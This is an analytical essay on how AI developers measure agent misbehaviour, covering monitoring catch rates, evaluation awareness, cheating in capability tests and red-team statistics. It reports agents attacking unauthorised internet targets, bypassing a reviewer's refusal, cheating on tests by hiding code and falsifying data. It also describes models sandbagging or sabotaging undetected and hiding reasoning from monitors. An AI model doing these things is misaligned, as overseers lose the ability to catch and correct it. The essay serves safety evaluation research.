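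Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" mainly because of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. According to the blog post, these incidents all took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A monitor that sampled whole runs at that rate would have had about a 2% chance of checking at least one of ten such runs.

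Anthropic discovered one failure involving its internal use of agents only because of the damage it caused. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against. If an agent had copied something instead of deleting it, the failure might have gone unnoticed.

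Anthropic also publishes results from synthetic attacks, and Charnock and colleagues cite catch rates above 80%. They also cite a test in which the monitoring Anthropic uses during training reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, cases in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in its task. Because the tester knows the right answers, such tests measure recall directly, unlike counts of alerts from real traffic.

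The result applies to attacks like the planted ones. In a deliberately adversarial version of the reward-hacking test, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that version unrealistically hard, and it may be right about today's models, but the two conditions show how much a catch rate depends on the difficulty of the attacks. OpenAI's latest monitor achieved a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but Tarre reports that OpenAI itself cautions that the test is easier than real deployments in several respects.

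### From a flag to a human reviewer

A monitor's catch rate, even if sound, covers only one stage of monitoring. GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to human review. OpenAI reports that its monitoring agreed perfectly with employee reports, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

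Suppose that coverage is 99.9%, the monitor flags 80% of the failures it reads, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what reaches them. The share of failures that reviewers escalate is

0.999 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50

The system misses half the failures, even though its owner could truthfully advertise 99.9% coverage. Raising coverage to 100% would increase the share caught by only 0.05 percentage points, while improving the filters from 70% to 80% would increase it by seven points. As with the billing agent, multiplying the rates is valid only if the company measures each one on failures that passed the previous stage.

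The filters must discard many false alarms. If ten of a million weekly runs are real failures, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 will produce about eight correct flags and 1,000 false ones. At Anthropic, about 50 runs a week reach manual review. To reduce the flags in this example to that number, the filters would have to discard 95% of them while keeping the eight correct ones.

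Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its pipeline, and occasionally updates its filters without measuring the effect on recall. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. Reviewers who are used to false alarms could make the same mistake with an agent's transcript.

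GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those transcripts that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a misaligned model might really carry out, since the second and third figures are informative only if they are.

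Anthropic's August report largely meets the first recommendation by giving sampling rates, though readers would also need the volume of each kind of traffic to work out how much the company monitors overall. The second and third recommendations would let readers replace the invented figures of 0.70 and 0.90 with measurements. A company could follow all five recommendations without publishing its monitor's specific weaknesses, which Anthropic reasonably leaves out of the public version of its report.

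The fourth recommendation matters because offline monitoring can't stop an action that has already happened, so a company could detect every attack without containing any of them. According to Tarre, OpenAI's monitor reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. If an agent takes a harmful action one hour into a ten-hour session, and review starts only when the session ends, the agent can continue for nine more hours before the review begins.

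The fifth is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by scheming models to imitate. Recorded incidents are the closest substitute, and there are more of them now than when OpenAI published its March figures.

The two companies publish all this voluntarily, so criticism could discourage them, and it shouldn't obscure that other developers have published less. The blogger thezvi, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He was moderately positive overall, presuming that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of any voluntary report have to presume the same. GovAI's recommendations would not change that, but they would make the published numbers easier to check against one another.

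### How many events zero alerts can conceal

The most reassuring figure in OpenAI's account is the zero at the highest severity level. Suppose that N such events took place in the monitored runs, and that the monitor recognises each one independently with probability r, its recall. The chance that it raises no alert is (1 − r)^N. Setting this equal to 5%, the threshold used earlier for clean records, gives

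N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

| Recall for the most serious events | Real events compatible with zero alerts |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 2 |
| 50% | about 4 |
| 10% | about 28 |
| 1% | about 298 |

The formula, unlike the rule of three, does not include the number of runs, so a monitor that checks 20 million transcripts without an alert could have missed as many events as one that checks 20,000.

However, even 298 events in 20 million runs is a rate of only about one in 67,000. OpenAI's count of zero is therefore good evidence that such events were uncommon in its coding traffic, if the monitor could recognise at least some of them. But the number of events may matter more for containment than the rate.

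Nobody knows which row of the table applies. Tarre reports that OpenAI acknowledged it can't yet confidently measure how many failures its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. A recall of 80% on planted attacks would be a doubtful guide to recall in real traffic, because the highest level is meant for scheming, and a scheming agent would by definition try to hide its actions. The monitor could also misgrade a serious event and place it among the 1,000 moderate alerts.

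The formula also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If all the serious events shared a feature that the monitor can't recognise, its recall for them would be zero, and the absence of alerts would put no limit on how many had occurred. A monitor built on a model from the same family as the agent may be more likely to have this problem. OpenAI reduces that risk by also running older models over the same transcripts.

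Anthropic similarly reported in its February 2026 risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, that neither its AI supervisors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to sabotage or the other serious harms the report considers. A small minority of employees had opted out of the monitoring, some because they worked with user data that needed stronger privacy protection. The company expected its follow-up investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but it had not evaluated them and warned that they might miss subtler forms.

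A developer can also report zero flags because its monitor was not running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests did not run on about 133 million exchanges from the vendors who supply Anthropic with human feedback, between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of their flags, so for eleven months there were no flags to review. The case concerns misuse by people rather than escapes by agents, but an agent monitor could fail in the same way. Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it still had. Excluding red-teaming, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is reassuring, but Anthropic could check only because it had kept those transcripts.

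### When employees and the monitor catch the same cases

OpenAI's other reassuring result, the monitor's agreement with employees, is similar to the evidence biologists use to estimate fish populations. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. In the simplest form of this method, called capture-recapture, the estimated population is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second.

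If a monitor finds 100 genuine failures and employees independently report 20, all of which the monitor also found, the estimated total is 100 × 20 / 20 = 100. That would mean the monitor found every failure.

The method works only if the failures that employees notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. Suppose the company's agents failed 200 times, and 100 of the failures were conspicuous, such as a deleted folder, while the other 100 were subtle. The monitor catches every conspicuous failure and no subtle ones. Employees notice 20 failures, all conspicuous. The monitor caught all 20, so its estimated recall is still 100%, but its true recall is 50%. If employees had noticed both kinds equally often, the monitor would have missed about ten of the 20 failures they reported, and the estimated total would have been close to the true total of 200.

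Recall estimates are also imprecise when they rest on few employee reports. If employees reported only five cases and the monitor caught all of them, its recall even for the kind of case employees report could be as low as 55% at the usual 5% significance level. If it caught all of 20 reported cases, the lower limit would be 86%.

OpenAI's monitor also found cases that employees had missed, which is evidence that it is useful alongside staff reports. After it flagged an agent that kept trying to get around an access restriction, OpenAI discovered that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. The company rewrote them, and similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. However, the extra cases don't show what share of all failures the monitor catches. In the invented example, it finds 80 failures that no employee reported and still misses half of the total.

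A better comparison needs a second source that doesn't favour conspicuous cases. A random sample of unflagged transcripts would qualify, but it is impractical when failures are rare. If 20 million runs include 100 subtle failures, a random sample of 10,000 runs has only about a 5% chance of including at least one. The company would do better to concentrate on runs where an agent had both an opportunity and a reason to exceed its permissions, or to plant subtle failures and count how many the monitor finds.

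### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

All of these estimates treat recall as fixed, but it can change with every new model. Much of a monitor's ability to catch misbehaviour comes from reading the agent's chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues cite an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which access to the agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for the extent to which a model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour.

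When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hid messages in seemingly unrelated reasoning.

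OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. An agent that can hide its conduct on request may never do so unprompted. However, *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI also reports decreases on its standard monitorability tests. Those tests include conditions where nobody pushes the model to evade. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the card.

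Training can accidentally add to the problem. Charnock and colleagues report that a technical error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on the contents of a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to produce reasoning that looks good, regardless of what it then does. Anthropic has since added technical safeguards against the error.

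Published counts are harder to interpret when a model is harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor caught the same share of both models' misbehaviour, this would mean Astra misbehaved about half as often. But the flags would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's.

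METR's experiment gives a rough idea of which explanation is more plausible. When the monitor had no access to the reasoning, its catch rate fell from 80% to 52%, which would reduce flags by about a third. Even if Astra's reasoning were useless to the monitor, a fall of one half would therefore still imply a real improvement of about 23%. This calculation is rough because METR's tasks and models were different, and misleading reasoning could hurt a monitor's performance more than having no reasoning. Astra was also better at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's separate alignment evaluations, which don't depend on flag counts. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real.

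OpenAI has responded by extending its monitoring to all tool use in Astra's public deployment, which takes significant computing power, and by calling for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The extension increases coverage, but the decline in monitorability means the monitor catches a smaller share of the misbehaviour, so a published coverage figure could rise while the monitor misses more. If OpenAI published the number of flags and the monitor's catch rate on comparable synthetic attacks for each model, readers could see how much of a fall in flags came from better behaviour.

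## Safety tests run under artificial conditions

Astra did better than Sol on alignment evaluations that OpenAI ran before release, mostly in scenarios it had constructed. Such tests avoid the main weakness of monitoring data, because the tester sets up the situation and decides in advance what counts as a failure. However, the result depends on that setup and on whether the model treats the situation as real.

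### From a scenario to a percentage

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test involving Auto-review, a feature of the company's coding tool Codex in which a second model blocks commands it classifies as unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Each test run begins just after such a refusal, with a flaw in the setup that the agent could use to bypass the reviewer. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or bypasses the reviewer. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed in 5% of runs, compared with the 0.0% already mentioned for Astra.

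Sol's 5% failure rate depends heavily on what the scorer counts as a failure. Sol disregarded a refusal in 5% of runs, but in nearly all of them it only retried a similar command. It got past a barrier, by exploiting the flaw, in 0.3% of runs. A report could give either figure as the failure rate, though the first is about 17 times the second.

Many safety tests use AI models as scorers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated audit in which one model tests Opus 5 twice in each of about 1,600 scenarios. Another model scores every transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models.

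The wording of a task can matter even more than the scoring. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester can thus get a much lower number by writing clearer instructions. (Clear instructions are also a real safety measure, and this result is good evidence that they work.)

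A model's training may also have included similar tasks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software flaws had affected results on benchmarks for writing exploits, so it built a new set from flaws of the previous three months. It built the Auto-review test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra at least could not have trained on the test itself.

Most test environments are imitations. To simulate internal coding tasks, OpenAI kept real conversations up to the last turn and had each model write a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. It then asked Sol to tell original runs from simulated ones. Sol mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would produce. According to OpenAI, a model that spots an imitation may behave better than usual or become careless because it believes nothing real is at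 stake.

An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts it covers. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, tried to redirect Astra with instructions planted in material it was reading. It succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, a single attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time. If the attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest, a single attempt would succeed 8.5% of the time. Outside testers can't always run as many attempts as they would like. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some have had only days with a model before its release, and that researchers often share one connection with a cap on its use.

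The developer then decides which results to publish. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test informed by the Hugging Face attack. In the system card, it reports 55.4% for what appears to be the same test at maximum reasoning effort. Both figures may be right, but a reader who sees only one won't know that the reasoning setting matters. The choice of comparison can also make a model look better. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that Google compared its new model with different predecessors on different measures, so that the new one always came out ahead.

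Leaving out a result can also be cautious. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation. The company explained, in a passage Willison quotes on his blog, that the model had often said it was in a test, so the results could not represent its behaviour in real situations. Anthropic could have told readers more by publishing the numbers with that warning.

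### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

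| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none stated |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. A model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

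Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated makes an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task anyway, while counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them avoids bias only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, but it is more likely to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise solve.

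METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. All of them depend on detecting the cheating, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that its prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

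A time horizon measures capability, but a containment test involves a similar choice about whether an unsuccessful escape attempt counts as a failure.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

METR found Sol's misbehaviour mildly reassuring because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and shared similar incidents. METR could become more worried about a successor that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. One way to investigate this is to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

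The simplest measure is how often the possibility of a test comes up in a model's chain of thought. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, this happened in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found rates for Astra of 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum in its own scenarios.

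Ordinary training can increase a model's awareness that it is being tested. In March 2026, OpenAI examined a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities. In OpenAI's September 2025 work with Apollo, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage. The rate on capability tests stayed at zero, so the model was not simply calling every test an alignment test.

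A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Opus 5 pairs of real deployment data and synthetic reproductions and asked which was which. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, but when nobody asked, it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs. The 95% figure measures how well the model can tell them apart when asked, and it may not do this unprompted.

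Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic has a tool that turns this activity into short written descriptions, and used it on an early version of Opus 5. In one expense-auditing task, the model noticed that two rules counted the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At that point the tool's description included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

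cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports results from a similar method for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judging model concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%.

These measures don't always agree. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes two of Anthropic's measures moving in opposite directions for the same model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares internal signals with stated awareness in open models and finds that the two can differ. In Olmo, a model family with public versions from each stage of training, the internal signal was present before any fine-tuning, grew during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then levelled off. OpenAI saw stated awareness rise during reinforcement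 learning, which usually comes later. One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to use a signal they already have. The Olmo results fit this explanation, because artificially changing the signal had a larger effect at each successive stage.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

To show that awareness of being tested lowers measured misbehaviour, researchers have to change only that awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this by adding one line to a prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. In a task with a planted shortcut, the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

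The post covers a few days' work and describes its results as very tentative. The added line may also have hinted at what the benchmark was measuring. Even so, both versions were given the same line, and only the newer one changed its behaviour much. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task with no planted trap, so its low cheating rate on planted traps may not carry over to other tasks.

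Anthropic has tested models while suppressing the internal activity that represents being in a test. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's report that this modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects on other evaluations. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, which found little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Awareness of being tested lowered measured misbehaviour in both models, but it mostly reduced their willingness to help people do harm, which is weaker evidence about containment. Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would do the same with real requests, and the test result would be accurate.

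In a related experiment, Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. According to Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, how often a model followed the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the models were older or smaller, and they only chose between two options, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave.

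Other results are only correlations, and they are mixed. While o3's stated awareness rose tenfold, its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased in many of the alignment tests. Between that stage and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in a test about falsifying logs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Both rose in a test of deliberate underperformance. If awareness were the main thing keeping misbehaviour down, metagaming and misaligned actions should have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the log test learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

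Astra received about half as many severe flags as Sol in the simulated coding tasks. Stated awareness doesn't explain the difference, which grew slightly, from 53% to about 57%, when OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed signs of it. Unstated awareness could still explain it. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness shaped a choice but says little about whether the choice got better or worse.

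Test recognition could make a model's measured failure rate much lower than its true rate, meaning its rate when it is unaware of being tested. If a model recognises a share a of its test runs, and its failure rate in those runs is k times its rate in the others, the measured rate is 1 − a + ak times the true rate. Taking Apollo's 50.6% for a, and assuming that the model never fails once it recognises a test (k = 0), the measured rate would be about half the true rate. If a were 95% and k were 0.2, roughly the ratio in the Fable 5.2 experiment, it would be about a quarter.

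In one Apollo scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Even quadrupling Astra's rate would leave it below 1%. However, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the three-day testing period. This caution is justified if Astra recognises nearly every test without mentioning it, because the tests could then understate its misbehaviour by any amount.

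### Testing with and without safeguards

Safeguards can also keep failures out of test results, so readers need to know which safeguards were active. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test a model's dangerous capabilities before adding safeguards, test its behaviour afterwards, and publish both sets of results. They found that, at the time, OpenAI had done this for o1, while Anthropic had reported only tests from before safeguards were added for Claude 3.5, and Google only tests from after they were added for Gemini 1.5.

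Their case study shows what each kind of test misses. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers turned those questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with less than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have made the two models look equally dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied with less than 15% of the requests, but it answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so someone who removed o1's safeguards would gain more. (The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, and used the chemistry questions as a substitute.)

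OpenAI's card for Astra includes a comparison that relates more directly to containment. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplace software with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table shows the share of runs with an outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With it (the default for users) |
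|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

If OpenAI had published only the results with the policy, readers would not know that the policy prevented more than half of Sol's failures. That matters to any customer who builds an agent on Sol without the policy. Publishing only the results without the policy would have made Sol appear to fail more than twice as often as it did under the default settings.

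The gap can be even wider with a technical barrier such as the billing agent's network block, because a test that counts only escapes records none of the attempts that the block stops.

Adding safeguards can worsen a system's safety scores. Anthropic reran part of its audit of Opus 5 with safety classifiers active and saw slightly worse results on several measures. The classifiers pass some conversations to the older Opus 4.8, which is less well aligned. Anthropic still believes the complete system is safer, partly because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm.

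### Tests that overstate failure

Many tests with safeguards off are also deliberately harsh. For the test informed by the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and added a second, forbidden route to an answer. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. In the simulated coding tasks, it received a severe flag in 0.135% of runs, about 400 times less often. The two tests count different behaviour, and the second relies on a monitor, so the ratio can't be used to adjust results from harsh tests. But OpenAI is right to caution that the 55.4% figure does not describe normal use.

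The number of failures a harsh situation adds in ordinary use depends on how often it occurs. If one in 10,000 real tasks gave Sol the same temptation with the same safeguards off, a failure rate of 55.4% would add about 55 failures per million tasks. Developers rarely publish how often such situations occur, though they could estimate it from their own logs.

An artificial test can also make a model look worse because the model misunderstands it. In the OpenAI study mentioned earlier, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' test results with similar situations in anonymised Codex logs. The models respected warnings less often in tests than in real use, with gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

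The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs in which they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attacker's trick. The researchers didn't assign these guesses, so the link is a correlation, and they caution that the test and real cases were only approximately matched.

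In the Astra system card's version of this test, Sol tried to get around the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. If the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found also applies to these two models, both figures overstate how often this would happen in real use. OpenAI could check by making the same comparison with each model's logs, which outsiders don't have.

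## What red teaming finds and what it leaves unknown

A test with a fixed scenario estimates how often a model fails in that scenario. A red team searches for any scenario in which the system fails, and changes its approach when an attempt doesn't work. If the team gets an agent out of the billing company's sandbox, and a second team can repeat the escape, they have shown that escape is possible. If the team finds no way out, there may be none, or the team may have missed it.

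The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but in late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The network had been vulnerable all along, but anyone who saw only Sol's results could have concluded that it was secure.

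AISI treats even Astra's successes as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), because the models may be capable of more. But the network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a defended company.

The number of failures a red team finds is a poor measure of how unsafe a system is, because it grows with the number of searchers and the time they spend. AISI reports that an exercise it ran with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but a smaller exercise on the same agents would have found fewer.

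### How much a failed search is worth

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio for clean benchmarks to red teaming. Let q1 be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. The evidence from n independent campaigns that all fail, measured in bits, is

n × |log2[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]|

If a red-teaming campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against a safe one, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to one ninth of what they were. That is about 3.2 bits of evidence, since each bit halves the odds. A reader who began at even odds would now put the probability that the system is unsafe at 10%. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000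 rather than 1 in 1,000.

If q1 and q0 are both 0.9, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. This team nearly always succeeds, whichever kind of system it attacks, so an occasional failure is no evidence of safety. With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.85, five failed campaigns provide 2.9 bits, less than one campaign by the first team. All three teams succeed 90% of the time against unsafe systems, and a report that gave only this figure would make them look equally good. (The rates are illustrations, not measurements of real teams.)

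A sandbox can be called "unsafe" if a way out exists and "safe" if none does. A team that checks its findings will almost never report an escape from a sandbox with no way out, so q0 is close to zero, and the evidence depends only on q1, the chance that the team reports an escape when a way out exists.

| Chance that the team finds an existing way out | Evidence from one failed campaign | Probability that a way out exists, starting from 50% |
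|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 bits | 9% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 33% |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 47% |
| 1% | 0.01 bits | 49.7% |

About 22 independent failed campaigns by the weaker team in the third row would provide as much evidence as one failed campaign by the team in the first row.

A hundred attempts by an expert count as one campaign if each attempt is informed by the last. A second independent campaign has to start afresh, with another operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misapply the formula in their own favour by counting each attempt as a campaign.

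Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that rate, a reader can't tell which row of the table applies. Even a published rate could be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently from the reference model.

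### When two success rates are comparable

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure they seek. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing such rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities would be worth comparing even if researchers knew them exactly. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year survival rate, for example, would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for.

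The paper's main example of incoherence is a study of jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The study reported 89% success for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. It counted the new jailbreak as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, but used only one response per request for the established jailbreak. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave an older open model unaltered harmful requests, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported 88% success for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, although the two studies used different judges.

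Errors by the judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack worked, can make a measured attack success rate invalid. The expected measured rate is the share of attacks that succeed and are recognised as successes, plus the share that fail but are wrongly counted as successes. Suppose that half of attacks succeed against each of two systems and that the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge recognises 90% of successes against the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failures, the measured rate is 60%. If it recognises 76% of successes against the second and wrongly counts 16% of failures, the measured rate is 46%. The first system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

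The requests may also be a bad measure of harm. One study reported success rates above 80% on requests meant to cover political activities that OpenAI prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests and found only one where complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two models. The newer model's measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. The judge with the lowest figure put the older model at 4.4% and the judge with the highest put it at 3.5%, so the two disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. A single human annotator found almost no difference between the models, though the study doesn't treat those labels as ground truth. All eight judges agreed on which of two attacks was far more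 effective, so a large enough difference can show up whichever judge is used.

Most of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed took their standard of harm from earlier datasets, classifiers or prompts, or gave none. Only five developed their own. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a first version of a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Escapes should be easier to judge than harmful text, since evaluators can check logs to see whether an agent reached a machine outside its limits. Tests still have to match in the number of attempts and the attacker's resources for their results to be comparable.

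### Published defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. Attackers' success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12, but the original tests had mostly replayed known attacks or used weak automated ones. In the new tests, attackers revised their attacks in response to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against PIGuard, one of the more resistant defences, they succeeded 71% of the time.

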